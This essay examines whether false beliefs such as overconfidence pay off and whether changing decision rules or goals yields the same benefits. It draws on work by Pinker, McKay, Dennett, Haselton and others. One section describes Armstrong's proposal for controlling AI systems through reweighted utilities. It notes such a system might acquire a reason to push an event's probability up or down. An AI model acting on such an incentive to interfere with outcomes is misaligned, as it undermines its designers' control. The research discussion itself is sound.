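# Useful false beliefs, and whether changing actions or goals gives the same benefits

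## The question, and four ways a false belief can pay

People sometimes seem to do better with a false belief than they would with a true one. Overconfident people start projects that cautious people avoid, and some of those projects succeed. A patient who underestimates the danger of an operation may be able to sleep the night before it. Psychologists, evolutionary biologists, economists and philosophers have studied such cases, and they disagree about whether the person needs the false belief. Perhaps she could keep an accurate belief and get the same benefit by changing what she does, the rule she uses to decide, or what she wants.

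Suppose a founder is deciding whether to start a company. Her real chance of success is 35%, and she will start only if she thinks the chance exceeds 50%. Starting would in fact be a good bet for her, but if she sees her chances accurately, she stays in her job and misses it. Three changes would get her to start. She could come to believe that her chance is 70%, lower her threshold to 30%, or come to care more about making the attempt, so that even a failed company would have some value to her. The percentages come from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who used them in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception* (2011) to compare the first two changes.

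*The evolution of misbelief* (McKay and Dennett, 2009) gives a working definition of belief as a state in which an organism endorses some state of affairs as actual. Beliefs come in degrees, which are expressed as probabilities. The founder's goals are the things she wants, and utility is a number for how much she values an outcome. Her decision rule turns her beliefs and goals into an action. The textbook rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

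Suppose success is worth 100 to the founder, the effort of trying has a disutility of 30 whether or not she succeeds, and staying put is worth 0. Starting then has an expected utility of 0.35 × 100 − 30 = 5, and she breaks even at a 30% chance of success. Under her 50% rule, she doesn't start and forgoes that expected gain of 5. If she believes her chance is 70%, she expects a gain of 40 and starts, but the actual expected utility is still 5. A change of goals alters her utilities instead of her estimate of the odds. If the effort really had a disutility of 50 for her, a 50% threshold would be justified, but if she came to value having tried at 20, her threshold would drop to 30%.

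What counts as a "good bet" depends on the measure, and the literature uses several. Pinker means good for survival and reproduction. Economists usually mean good by the agent's own preferences, and many psychologists measure happiness or health. McKay and Dennett warn against treating these measures as equivalent, since natural selection will favour a painful path if it leaves more descendants. An illusion can therefore be beneficial by one measure and harmful by another.

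It is also not obvious what makes a belief of 70% false. An accurate probability is one that fits the evidence, and about 35 in 100 ventures like hers succeed. If her company succeeds, 70% will look like the better guess, but a single outcome is weak evidence of which probability was accurate. In *Real self-deception*, the philosopher Alfred Mele (1997) connects degrees of belief to plain belief by reading "she believes it" as "her degree of belief is above 0.5". On that reading, the founder who moves from 35% to 70% goes from not believing that she will succeed to believing it.

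Yudkowsky (2009), in *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?*, an essay for the online forum LessWrong, distinguishes epistemic rationality, which is systematically improving the accuracy of one's beliefs, from instrumental rationality, which is systematically achieving one's values. Probability theory sets the standard for the first. Someone who thinks Bill is more likely to be an accountant who plays jazz than to play jazz violates one of its laws, because every accountant who plays jazz plays jazz. Decision theory sets the standard for the second, and the founder with the 50% rule falls short of it even though her beliefs meet the first standard. If she keeps refusing good bets because of her rule, she has a behavioural bias, a tendency towards one kind of mistaken choice. If she kept overrating her chances, she would have a cognitive bias, a systematic departure of her beliefs from what the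 evidence supports. Her case is awkward because the cognitive bias would cancel the behavioural one, so as long as she follows her rule, she would make better choices with less accurate beliefs.

### Lucky falsehoods and reliable ones

Almost any false belief can turn out well once. McKay and Dennett repeat an example from the philosopher Stephen Stich, in which Harry correctly believes that his flight leaves at 7:45, catches it, and dies when it crashes. Had he wrongly believed that it left at 8:45, he would have missed it and lived. But a person who regularly believed that flights left an hour later than they do would usually miss them and gain nothing. Natural selection does not respond to freak cases like Harry's either. The interesting false beliefs are those that help their holder repeatedly, in recognisable kinds of situations, and help because they are false.

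That last condition is stricter than it looks, because for a false belief to be useful in its own right, the holder must be better off with it than she would have been with the truth in the same situation. A smoke detector that errs towards false alarms is better than one that errs towards missing fires, but the false alarms themselves do its owner no good. McKay and Dennett point out that a detector that caught every fire and never gave a false alarm would be better still. Similarly, a mind biased towards optimism might do better on average than an unbiased one, even if each of its errors did harm.

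McKay and Dennett looked for a manufactured device that misinforms its user for the user's own good, and ended up inventing one, an alarm clock that sets itself ten minutes ahead during the night and corrects itself later in the day. Its owner gets up in time because the reading is wrong. But once she works out what the clock does, she subtracts the ten minutes and stays in bed. A useful false belief could fail in the same way if the part of the mind that uses it learns to discount it.

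### Four routes from belief to benefit

In the founder's case as told so far, the belief matters only because it tips her own choice toward starting. Similarly, a walker might find mushrooms she cannot identify, decide that they are poisonous, and leave them. If she is wrong, she loses only some food, and over many walks the habit may save her life. But she could leave the mushrooms just as easily while believing, accurately, that they might be poisonous. McKay and Dennett make the same point about crossing a road. People look both ways even when they are almost sure that nothing is coming, which shows only that they think something might be.

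Direct change means changing the action, the decision rule or the goal while the belief stays accurate. It looks easiest on this route, because the belief affects the walker's welfare only through what she does, so anything else that gets her to do the same thing gives her the same benefit. Pinker goes further, arguing that changing the rule is the better design because a false belief would also distort every other decision that draws on it.

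False beliefs can also correct for some other fault in the person who holds them, such as impatience. Impatience is one reason someone might demand a 50% chance for a bet that breaks even at 30%. *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2002) models a person who can incur a cost c now for a chance p of a benefit V later. When she plans ahead, she thinks the effort is worthwhile if p exceeds c/(δV), where δ is her ordinary discount on later rewards. When the time comes to act, she multiplies all future rewards by a further factor β, which is less than 1, so she acts only if p exceeds c/(βδV). If c is 30% of V, δ is 1 and β is 0.6, the two thresholds are 30% and 50%, the same as the founder's.

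A student has this problem on a small scale if she resolves on Sunday to revise every evening, but on Monday would rather rest. If she overrates how much an evening's work will raise her chance of passing, she may sit down and do it. Changing her decision rule directly is harder for her than for the walker, because the rule itself is at fault. She may already know that she gives too much weight to tonight, but telling her to use a lower threshold amounts to telling her to stop being impatient.

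A false belief can also help a person by changing how others react to him. A job applicant who overrates his own ability answers without hesitating, and the interviewer hires him. Bénabou and Tirole call this the signalling value of self-confidence, because a person who believes that he has some quality, "rightly or wrongly", finds it easier to convince others of it. The benefit comes from the interviewer's decision, so the applicant gains nothing by adjusting his own threshold for applying. He could keep an accurate view of himself and act confident, but whether that works as well depends on how good interviewers are at detecting pretence. The theory that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better also depends on how well people detect pretence.

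Finally, being in a mental state can have effects of its own, apart from any decision it changes. *Finite Rational Self-Deceivers*, by the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen, describes a soccer player who is nervous because her coach may be angry if she plays badly. The evidence suggests that he is the angry type. Believing that he would not be angry would calm her and help her play better, and she talks herself into it by dwelling on the few signs that he is nice. She has already chosen to play as well as she can, so the benefit does not depend on crossing a decision threshold, and a new decision rule would leave her just as nervous. A change of goals might help, since a player who did not mind the coach's anger could stay calm while expecting it, but she may have good reasons to mind. Comfort is another benefit of this kind. Bénabou and Tirole allow that people may simply enjoy thinking well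 of themselves, in which case a flattering self-image is itself a source of utility.

One false belief can help in all four ways at once. The founder who believes her chance of success is 70% starts her company, keeps working through a bad second year when she would otherwise have given up, impresses investors, and sleeps well. With the investors' money, her actual chance may rise above 35%. If she had instead accepted a lower chance of success, she would still have started the company, but she might have gained none of the other benefits. So even if overconfident founders do better, we can conclude little about whether they needed the overconfidence unless we know how it helped them.

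### Self-deception, and what it is not

The founder could arrive at 70% in several ways, and not all of them are self-deception. She might have read a misprinted market report, which would be a simple error. Or she might have heard a lot about companies that succeeded and little about the ones that quietly closed, and judged her chances from that. This is what Mele calls a "cold" bias, one with no wish behind it. People make the same sort of mistake when they judge that more English words begin with "r" than have it as their third letter. They have no stake in the answer, but words are easier to recall by their first letter.

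In self-deception, a person forms or keeps a false belief against the evidence because they are motivated to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Self-Deception* (2006, revised 2023) gives a similar minimal description and adds that the person may behave in ways that suggest some awareness of the truth. A self-deceived founder has seen reliable figures that point to 35%. She badly wants to run a company and the figures upset her, so her attention keeps drifting to two enthusiastic customers until 70% seems about right.

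Wishful thinking is similar to self-deception, and philosophers distinguish the two in different ways. For Van Leeuwen, a wishful thinker believes what she wants to believe when her evidence does not settle the matter, whereas a self-deceiver believes it even though her evidence, by her own standards, favours the opposite. Others hold that only the self-deceiver intends to mislead herself.

Mele describes an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda that bears on whether any such intention is necessary. Kunda gave 75 women and 86 men an article alleging that caffeine puts women at risk of a breast disease. Women who drank a lot of caffeine were significantly less convinced than women who drank little, and less convinced than the men. Among the men, heavy drinkers were if anything slightly more convinced than light ones. When the article described only modest hazards, the gap between the two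 groups of women disappeared. This pattern is hard to explain without a motive, since everyone read the same text. It does not show that the doubters were wrong, or that they first accepted the article and then argued themselves out of it. Mele suggests that they read it more critically, or less carefully, because it threatened them, and that people can do either without planning to.

This bears on a long dispute about how self-deception works. On the traditional model, it works like deceiving someone else. A liar knows the truth and gets another person to believe a falsehood, so the self-deceiver must believe both the truth and the falsehood, and must also be fooled by her own trick. Pinker keeps a version of the first requirement. For Pinker, self-deception takes two representations of the same fact, one accurate and one systematically inaccurate, and the part of the mind with the accurate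 one must control what information reaches the other part. Without that condition, he argues, "self-deception" would mean no more than inaccuracy. A thermostat that reads too low is inaccurate, but it would be odd to say it deceives itself. Pinker was commenting on a theory by William von Hippel and Robert Trivers. Their reply, *Reflections on self-deception* (2011), addresses ten questions from commentators, including whether self-deception needs dual representations, and concludes that none of them requires major changes.

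Mele rejects the model altogether. He argues that to deceive someone can simply mean to cause them to believe something false, as he did when he sincerely but wrongly told his son that some keys were on his desk. On his account, a person deceives herself if her desires lead her to treat the evidence in a biased way, this leads her to a false belief, and the evidence she has supports the opposite. She need never have believed the truth. Van Leeuwen doesn't require this second belief either.

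Critics object that such accounts leave out the tension typical of real cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a student, Ellen, who insists that she is doing well in biology but refuses to look at her test results and feels sudden dread when her teacher emails, as if she knows she is doing badly. Mele replies that a suspicion would be enough to produce the dread, and in Ellen's case it probably would. His reply is less convincing for people whose whole conduct contradicts what they say, and philosophers have not settled what those people believe.

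The answer affects how much harm a useful false belief is likely to do. If Pinker is right about what self-deception requires, a self-deceived founder still has the 35% figure stored somewhere in her mind, and it may make her hesitate when the bank asks her to put up her house as collateral. If Mele is right, she may have only an uneasy feeling, and she will decide about the house based on the 70% figure.

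## The case for changing the decision rule and keeping the belief accurate

The founder will start her company if she believes her chance of success is 70%, or if she lowers her threshold to 30%. Pinker argues that evolution should have favoured the lower threshold. Natural selection acts on what an animal does, because its survival and reproduction depend on its behaviour. The internal steps behind that behaviour make no difference in themselves. So whenever a false belief would produce a useful behaviour, an accurate belief with a different decision rule could produce it too.

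The two designs work equally well for a single decision, but a mind usually uses the same belief for several. Pinker illustrates this with a man who puts on a sweater whenever his thermometer reads 65 degrees Fahrenheit or less, and who keeps finding that he is too warm. He could alter the thermometer to read five degrees too high, or wait until 60 degrees to put on the sweater. Either change would stop him from overdressing. But he also uses the thermometer to decide when to bring in his potted plants. On a 30-degree night, the altered thermometer reads 35, so he leaves the plants out and they die.

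Distorting a belief would do no damage elsewhere if the belief affected only one decision. But Pinker argues that an animal with a single use for a piece of information would not need a separate belief about it, because a reflex leading straight from stimulus to response would be enough.

The founder's estimate of her chances has more than one use. Suppose her employer offers her a promotion that would make staying worth 20, while starting the company is really worth 5. She should now stay. If she believes that her chance is 70%, she values starting at 40, turns the promotion down and loses 15. She would make the same mistake with an accurate belief if she applied the 30% threshold mechanically, because that threshold was right only when staying was worth nothing. With the promotion on offer, she needs a 50% chance to break even. To see that she falls short, she has to know that her chance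 is 35%, which she no longer does if she has talked herself into 70%. The best rule for her therefore recalculates the threshold from what is at stake in each decision.

In *Mice Managing Mistakes*, the psychologist Robert Kurzban (2012) compares two ways a mouse could decide whether to jump a trench to reach a piece of cheese. If the cheese has value B to her, a fall would do her harm C, and her chance of clearing the trench is p, jumping is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C. One mouse makes this calculation from her best estimates. Another raises her estimate of p when the cheese is large, lowers it when the cheese is small, and jumps whenever the adjusted estimate is above 50%. With the right adjustments, both mice make the same jumps. But the second mouse has to work out whether a jump is worthwhile before she knows how far to adjust, and she then replaces an accurate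 estimate with a false one. If she has lowered her estimate and stayed put because the cheese is small, and a cat then appears, she will underestimate her chance of escaping across the trench and may run somewhere worse.

Kurzban adds that a mouse who already weighs costs and benefits correctly would do worse if large pieces of cheese also made her optimistic, because she would count the size of the cheese twice. Likewise, if the founder has the correct 30% threshold but doubles every estimate of her chances, she will judge a 16% chance to be 32% and start the company, at an expected loss of 14.

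Kurzban claims only that accurate estimates are the better design, all else being equal. Pinker makes an exception for cases where other people are trying to detect deception, for which he finds von Hippel and Trivers's theory convincing. He does not extend the exception to optimism that only motivates the optimist. Anyone who thinks evolution inflated people's beliefs to motivate them has to explain why that would be a better design than accurate beliefs with a more adventurous decision rule, and the fact that many people are overconfident does not explain it.

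### How weak a belief can justify acting

A 50% threshold, which means acting on whatever is more likely than not, is right only when the two possible mistakes are equally harmful. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, work out how far the threshold should move when one mistake is worse than the other.

Suppose that failing to act when action would have been worthwhile causes z times as much loss as acting when it would not have been. Let the smaller loss be 1, and let p be the probability that acting will be worthwhile. Holding back then has an expected loss of p × z, and acting has an expected loss of 1 − p. Acting is better when p × z > 1 − p, or equivalently when p > 1/(1 + z).

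| Cost of the expensive mistake, as a multiple of the cheap one (z) | Lowest probability that justifies acting |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |

If the worse mistake is three times as bad as the other, the threshold is 1/4, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1/100. Going from equally bad mistakes to a ratio of 3 lowers the threshold by 25 percentage points, while going from 3 to 99 lowers it by only another 24. People can therefore have good reason to act on something they think is unlikely even when one mistake is only a few times worse than the other.

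The founder's 30% comes from the same formula. She loses 30 if she starts a company that fails, and misses a net gain of 70 if she doesn't start one that would have succeeded. The ratio is 70/30, or about 2.3, and 1/(1 + 2.3) is about 30%. Her 50% rule treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

Real people do not follow such a rule perfectly, so McKay and Efferson's full model allows for noise by making a person steadily more likely to act as the expected advantage of acting grows. The probability that she acts is at least A only if p exceeds [1/(1 + z)] × [1 + ln(A/(1 − A))/(λk)], where k is the loss from the less harmful mistake and λ measures how strongly her choices respond to payoffs. If A is 90% and λk is 3, the values that McKay and Efferson use for their graph, the second factor is about 1.73. When z is 3, p then has to exceed about 43% instead of 25%. Noise raises the whole curve of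 required belief against z without changing where it is steepest.

McKay and Efferson's running example is the actor George Clooney in a bar. In it, missing an opportunity is so much worse for him than a slap in the face that he should approach a woman if there is even a 1% chance that she is receptive. If he knows that 2% of women are receptive, he should approach every woman he meets, although he will get slapped 98% of the time. An onlooker might conclude that he overestimates his appeal, but his estimate is exactly right.

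Clooney therefore has an extreme behavioural bias, since he collects many slaps and misses no opportunities, but he has no cognitive bias. McKay and Efferson judge beliefs against those of a Bayesian, someone who revises probabilities in light of evidence exactly as probability theory requires, and Clooney's beliefs meet that standard.

### Error management theory

The distinction between behavioural and cognitive bias matters most for error management theory, an influential account of why human judgement often errs in predictable directions. In *The Paranoid Optimist*, Haselton and Nettle (2006) argue that when one type of mistake was consistently more harmful over evolutionary history, natural selection favoured a bias towards the less harmful one. They apply this to many findings, including that people expect approaching sounds to arrive sooner than they do, men overestimate women's sexual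 interest, and women underestimate men's willingness to commit. They also apply it to overconfidence, writing that a positive illusion is better than an unbiased belief when trying and failing would do little harm compared with the benefit of success.

Their own arithmetic supports a weaker claim. In one of their examples, an animal sees something long and thin that might be a snake. Sticks are nine times as common as snakes, and the animal loses 1 unit by moving away needlessly and up to 50 by failing to notice a snake. When that loss is 50, they calculate, the animal should treat the object as a snake even if a stick is more than five times as likely as a snake to produce what it sees. Once we also account for how common sticks are, the chance that the object is a snake is only about 2%, which is also the value of 1/(1 + z) when z is 50. An animal could therefore follow this rule while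 being correctly 98% sure that it was looking at a stick.

Haselton and Nettle call this adopting the belief that there is a snake, but they define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". McKay and Efferson object that this definition fails to distinguish belief from behaviour. A man who thinks a woman is almost certainly not interested in him may still approach her, and by this definition he has adopted the belief that she is interested. If error management theory is only the claim that people should lean towards the less harmful mistake, McKay and Efferson agree with it, but that claim follows from ordinary expected utility theory and does not support holding false beliefs.

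McKay and Dennett had raised the same objection a year earlier. They argued that many of the theory's examples could come from cautious policies of the form "when in doubt, do x". They also suggested finding out what someone really believes by making the two mistakes equally bad. A pedestrian who looks both ways on an empty road might well bet that no car was coming if his life depended on being right.

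The stronger version of the theory would need to assume that something prevents people from forming accurate beliefs, as the example of approaching sounds shows. Being ready early is useful, but a person can do that while knowing exactly when the object will arrive. McKay and Efferson therefore argue that, all else being equal, an accurate estimate with some time to spare is better than an estimate that is always too early. But if people can't form accurate estimates, for instance because the brain circuits needed would use too much energy, it is better for them to err on the early side. McKay and Efferson regard this as the theory's one new claim, and they point out that published versions of the theory had left out the premise about constraints on which the claim depends.

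For optimism, the philosopher Anneli Jefferson finds both evidence against the theory and conceptual problems in matching it to the existing data. A newer version of the theory, described by Fox (2024), comes closer to Pinker's position. It proposes that people inherit an ability to adjust how much evidence they require before concluding that some important condition holds. A person's biases would then reflect the harms he has learned about in his own life as well as those his distant ancestors faced.

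### Telling a distorted belief from a cautious rule

People might hold false beliefs even if they don't need them in principle, but it is hard to tell from their behavior whether they do. McKay and Efferson extend their model to a person who is unsure about the stakes as well as the state of the world. She estimates the probability that acting will benefit her, the probability that one mistake is worse than the other, and how much worse it is. Raising any of these three estimates makes her more likely to act. If we see only that she acts often, we can't tell which estimate is high or whether any is inaccurate.

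Even laboratory experiments designed to remove this difficulty can run into it. McKay and Efferson discuss one by Wilke and Barrett, who asked people to predict whether the next item in a sequence would be a hit, such as a fruit, or a miss. Every correct answer earned the same amount, so both kinds of mistake lost the same amount. People guessed as if they expected streaks, even though the sequences were as random as coin tosses. But no way of guessing earned more than any other, so someone who knew the sequences were random could have guessed the same way. The guesses therefore don't show that people held a false belief about the sequences.

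In a better test, accurate and inaccurate beliefs would lead to different predictions. McKay and Efferson propose telling people that a sequence contains exactly 50 hits and 50 misses. After two hits, only 48 of the remaining 98 items are hits, so a person with accurate beliefs should predict a miss. Anyone who still predicted another hit would earn less on average, and that choice would be hard to explain without a false belief.

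The evidence about sexual interest is somewhat stronger. In a 1982 study by Abbey, men and women who did not know each other talked in pairs while hidden observers of both sexes watched. The male observers saw more sexual intent in the women than the female observers did. Both groups watched the same conversations, so at least one seems to have been systematically wrong. McKay and Efferson allow that men and women may instead have arrived with different expectations, each justified by their earlier experience. The observers were only rating a conversation and had no opportunity of their own to lose, so their ratings are much better evidence of a biased belief than Clooney's high rate of approaches would have been.

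Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, built an experiment to separate the effect of error costs from the effect of biased beliefs. They began with a model in which people choose one after another, each using a noisy private signal about which of two states the world is in and what they can learn from earlier choices. When one mistake is worse than the other, people in the model often choose the option that avoids it while correctly believing that this choice is probably wrong. A bias in how they read their signals can also mislead them, but only a strong bias reliably drives their beliefs away from the truth. With a weaker bias, their beliefs usually still move toward the truth but never fully reach it.

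The experiment, which followed the same plan, involved 670 people in 20 sessions at the University of Zurich. In each round, one person rolled a die out of sight of the others, and the state was red on a 1 or a 2 and blue otherwise. The other participants, usually 34, then guessed the colour in turn. Before guessing, each saw a private signal that matched the state 60% of the time. In half of the treatments, a correct guess earned 3 Swiss francs and a wrong one lost 3. In the other half, these amounts rose to 6 francs when the state was red, so missing red cost twice as much as missing blue.

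Suppose someone with accurate beliefs has only the die and her own signal to go on. A red signal raises the probability of red from 33% to 43%, and a blue signal lowers it to 25%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, she should guess red only when its probability exceeds 50%, so she should always guess blue. If missing red is twice as bad as missing blue, the threshold falls to 33%, so she should guess whichever colour her signal shows. She would then guess red about 47% of the time instead of never.

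Participants guessed red 16.9% of the time with equal costs and 58.8% of the time with unequal costs. Both figures are higher than the calculation predicts, but the size of the increase is close to the prediction. The higher stakes contained no information about the roll of the die. They could conceivably have frightened people into thinking that red was more likely, since Efferson and colleagues recorded guesses and not probability estimates, but the result can be explained without assuming this.

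The second manipulation kept the payoffs the same but changed how the instructions described them. In the neutral version, the participant's income would rise or fall, while in the other, "we" would reward or punish the participant if the state was red. Efferson and colleagues hoped that this wording would trigger a tendency to see hidden agents behind events, which some psychologists call hyperactive agency detection. According to the theory, this bias evolved because overlooking an enemy was more dangerous than imagining one. If the wording had triggered the bias, participants should have guessed red more often, but it had no detectable effect.

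The null result may mean that people have no such bias, or that a few words about rewards and punishments failed to trigger it or triggered it only weakly. Under the model, a weak bias would be hard to see in people's choices. Efferson and colleagues acknowledge these possibilities and mention another recent study that also found no positive evidence for the bias. The result is therefore weak evidence against one proposed bias, tested in one way. It does not bear directly on overconfidence, which the experiment did not try to induce. The finding about costs is more informative, because it shows that a modest difference in stakes can produce the kind of lopsided behaviour that psychologists have often explained by distorted beliefs.

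The experiment also suggests that a whole group can settle on the wrong answer even if each member makes reasonable use of the others' guesses. In half of the treatments, everyone could see the earlier guesses. This did not reliably change the average number of red guesses, but when the costs were unequal, some groups drifted towards red and others towards blue.

### Whether evolution took the simpler route

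Defenders of error management theory accept that biased action can give the same benefits as false belief. In *Error management theory and the evolution of misbeliefs*, Haselton and Buss (2009) reply that false beliefs were probably still part of what evolved. They observe that selection may have produced such beliefs even if it could have worked without them. They suggest that a man's overestimate of a woman's interest motivates him to court her, calms his fear of rejection, and may sometimes turn her indifference into interest.

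McKay and Dennett argue in *Our Evolving Beliefs About Evolved Misbelief* (2009) that a bold rule for action would supply the motivation just as well. They find it odd that selection would first give men a fear of rejection and then a false belief to counteract it, although they accept that only evidence can settle whether this happened. They find the third suggestion more promising, because women might be attracted by the confidence itself. The benefit would then come from someone else's reaction, and Pinker also makes an exception for benefits of this kind.

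Evolution produces some odd arrangements because selection can only modify what already exists. McKay and Dennett's example is belief in gods who punish wrongdoing. According to one theory, such beliefs spread because they stopped people from cheating when they were likely to be caught. A cautious rule about cheating would have had the same effect without belief in gods. But if people already believed in supernatural beings for other reasons, it may have been easier for selection to modify that belief than to produce a new rule. McKay and Dennett conclude that nobody yet knows whether misinforming itself or adjusting its policies is less demanding for a mind, and that the answer depends on the demands of particular mechanisms.

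This limits Pinker's argument. The argument shows that a false belief is the worse design if a mind can have either, so the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that evolution selected the false belief. But it can't show that both designs were available. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, reach a similar view from biology. They distinguish cognitive biases, which can be optimal, from outcome biases, which are suboptimal. They think proposals that overconfidence evolved to win conflicts, or that self-deception evolved to deceive others, still have crucial gaps. They suggest a satisfactory theory may have to explain how the constraints on the mechanisms behind behaviour evolved. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of error*, also treat cognitive constraints as part of the explanation for biased decisions.

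McKay and Dennett make an exception for positive illusions, the flattering beliefs people hold about themselves, their prospects and those they love. After rejecting the other candidates they considered, including delusions and religious belief, they conclude that these illusions are the best case of false beliefs that evolved because they were useful. Some of their examples concern action. An athlete may have to believe she will win gold to have any chance of silver, and parents who overrate their children may take better care of them. A bolder decision rule, or stronger devotion to the child, might achieve as much. Their other examples concern health, such as patients who seem to do better when they are unrealistically hopeful. The proposed benefit here comes through the body's response to stress, so it is not obvious that any change in the decision rule would replace it.

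Even then, if hope helps by calming the stress response, selection could have calmed that response directly and left the patient's beliefs accurate. McKay and Dennett agree that this would be the simpler explanation if the nervous system alone registered the optimistic assessment. But patients also express their unrealistic hopes when they answer questionnaires, so McKay and Dennett infer that the benefit probably could not have evolved unless the whole person was misinformed. The answers are good evidence that the patients hold the beliefs, but much weaker evidence that the benefit depended on those beliefs. In their reply to critics, McKay and Dennett describe the claim as tentative. Wilson and Lynn (2010) think that useful false beliefs are far more common than McKay and Dennett allow, but they too consider the case for positive illusions weak.

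## When a change of goals produces the same choices as a change of beliefs

The founder can also change her goals while keeping accurate beliefs and still maximising expected utility. For almost any false belief about something outside her control, some change of goals leads to exactly the same choices.

Let P(s) be the true probability of a state of the world s, let P′(s) be the false probability that an overconfident person gives it, and let u(s, a) be the utility of taking action a in that state. The overconfident person values each action by adding up P′(s) × u(s, a) over all the states. Now take a person with accurate beliefs, and multiply each of her utilities by the ratio of the false probability to the true one:

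u′(s, a) = u(s, a) × P′(s)/P(s)

To find the expected utility of an action, she multiplies each u′(s, a) by P(s) and adds the results. In each product, P(s) cancels and leaves P′(s) × u(s, a), which is what the overconfident person adds up. The two people get the same total for every action, so they make the same choices.

Suppose a bet pays 10 if X happens and loses 4 if it doesn't, and declining is worth 0. The true probability of X is 0.2, but an overconfident person thinks it is 0.4.

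| | X happens | X doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| False probability | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Weight (false ÷ true) | 2 | 0.75 |
| Original utility of betting | 10 | −4 |
| Reweighted utility of betting | 20 | −3 |

With accurate beliefs and the original utilities, the bet is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 4 = −1.2. The false belief makes it look worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 4 = +1.6, and the reweighted utilities also give 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 3 = +1.6. The founder gains 70 if her company succeeds and loses 30 if it fails. She values starting it at 40 whether she believes it has a 70% chance of success or keeps her accurate belief and values success at 140 and failure at about −14.

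In *Utility vs Probability* (2015), Stuart Armstrong derived a version of this result while looking for ways to control AI systems. Armstrong wanted a system to act as if some event were more likely than it was, but thought it dangerous to give the system a false belief, partly because the belief might not be stable. Doubling all the utilities in worlds where the event happens has the same effect on choices as doubling the odds of the event.

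The weights continue to produce the same choices as new evidence arrives, provided that both people interpret it in the same way. Suppose they hear news that is twice as likely if X won't happen as if it will. The accurate person's probability of X falls from 20% to 11%, and the overconfident person's from 40% to 25%. The bet is now worth −0.5 to the overconfident person and about −0.44 to the accurate person, who still values winning at 20 and losing at −3. The totals differ slightly because each person rescales her probabilities to add up to 1, but this affects all her options equally, so it doesn't change her choice. Both give up the bet once the evidence favours "not X" by more than five to three.

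### Where the substitution fails

The formula divides by the true probability, so it gives no answer when that probability is zero. Suppose a raffle's organisers forgot to put one woman's number in the drum. She may pay for her ticket if she believes she might win, but if she knows she can't, no prize is large enough to make the ticket worth buying.

A commenter on *Utility vs Probability* worked out the general condition under which a change of goals produces the same choices between two actions as a change of beliefs. How a person responds to all possible evidence depends on one number for each state, the state's prior probability multiplied by the advantage of one action over the other in that state. An accurate person can match an overconfident person's numbers only if she gives some probability to every state that the overconfident person thinks possible.

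Her utilities must also be free to differ between states, which can require strange goals. Suppose one ticket pays 10 if X happens, another pays 10 if it doesn't, and the true probability of X is 40%. Someone who believes it is 60% will choose the ticket on X. A person with accurate beliefs who simply prefers more money to less will never choose that ticket, however much she values money, because it offers a smaller chance of the same prize. To make the same choice, she has to value the 10 more if X happens than if it doesn't.

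The substitution can also fail when a person's actions influence the state. Suppose the accurate person with reweighted utilities has taken the first bet and finds a way to raise the chance of X from 20% to 30%. Winning is worth 20 to her and losing −3, so the increase is worth 2.3. In ordinary expected utility theory, adding 100 to every utility doesn't change any choice. But if we add 100 before applying the weights, winning becomes 220 and losing 72, and the same increase is worth 14.8. If we subtract 100 instead, winning becomes −180 and losing −78, and she will want X to become less likely.

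Armstrong considered choosing the constant so that the system expects the same utility whether or not X happens, which would leave it with no reason to interfere. But the designer would need to know the system's own probabilities, and later events can make the two expected utilities unequal again. If X is a coin toss and someone the system dislikes bets on it, the system's expected utility will depend on how the coin lands. Using a separate weight for each action would make the changed goals produce the same choices as the changed beliefs, but the weights would have to reflect how the overconfident person thinks each action affects the odds. Beliefs that alter their own chances of coming true cause a different problem, because the person with accurate beliefs then faces different odds from the overconfident person.

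Finally, the weights no longer produce the same choices if the overconfident person misreads evidence. Suppose she ignores the bad news about X and stays at 40%. She still takes the bet, while the accurate person with utilities of 20 and −3 declines it. To keep matching her choices, the accurate person would need new weights of 3.6 and 0.675, and might need another set after the next piece of news. Self-deception typically involves this kind of misreading, so a fixed change of goals can reproduce the effect of a self-deceived founder's initial optimism but not the effect of her dismissing bad news.

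In a second post, *Utility, probability and false beliefs* (2015), Armstrong compares false beliefs that respond to evidence in different ways. Suppose someone picks at random between a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. One agent doubles its odds of heads once and then learns normally. It starts with a 67% probability of heads and slightly overestimates the chance that the first coin was picked. If it learns that the second coin is in use, its probability of heads falls to 18%. Another agent judges accurately which coin is in use, but puts heads at 67% with either. Armstrong shows that an agent with accurate beliefs and altered goals can copy both, although to copy the second, its utilities must depend on which coin is in use. Such an agent cannot copy one that keeps its odds of heads fixed and reinterprets everything else to fit, unless the agent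 being copied is certain of heads or tails.

### Goals that no false belief can copy

Some changes of goals have no equivalent change of belief, because a change of goals can alter which action a person would prefer if she knew the state. A false belief alters only how much weight she gives to each state.

Suppose the founder's effort has a disutility of 50, and she comes to value having tried at 60. Starting then leaves her 10 better off even if her company fails, so she will start even if she knows it will fail. Optimism can't produce this behaviour, because an overconfident founder with her old goals would stop once she learned that failure was certain. The commenter's proof explains why this holds in general. Changing the probability of a state can shrink or enlarge an action's advantage in that state, but can't turn it into a disadvantage. A smaller change of goals may still be equivalent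 to a change of belief. If she valued having tried at only 20, she would make the same decisions about starting as if she had kept her old goals and believed her chance of success was about 56%.

Another commenter on *Utility vs Probability* worried that people could use the substitution to treat anyone with different values as merely mistaken about the facts. Armstrong replied that this would not be easy, because describing someone who minimises a complicated utility function as maximising it under false beliefs would require redefining the entire universe.

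### What choices reveal about beliefs

Economists and philosophers both struggle to infer people's beliefs from their choices, because people with different beliefs and goals can make the same choices. A football fan might place the same bets against her own team because she expects it to lose or because she would value the money more if it lost.

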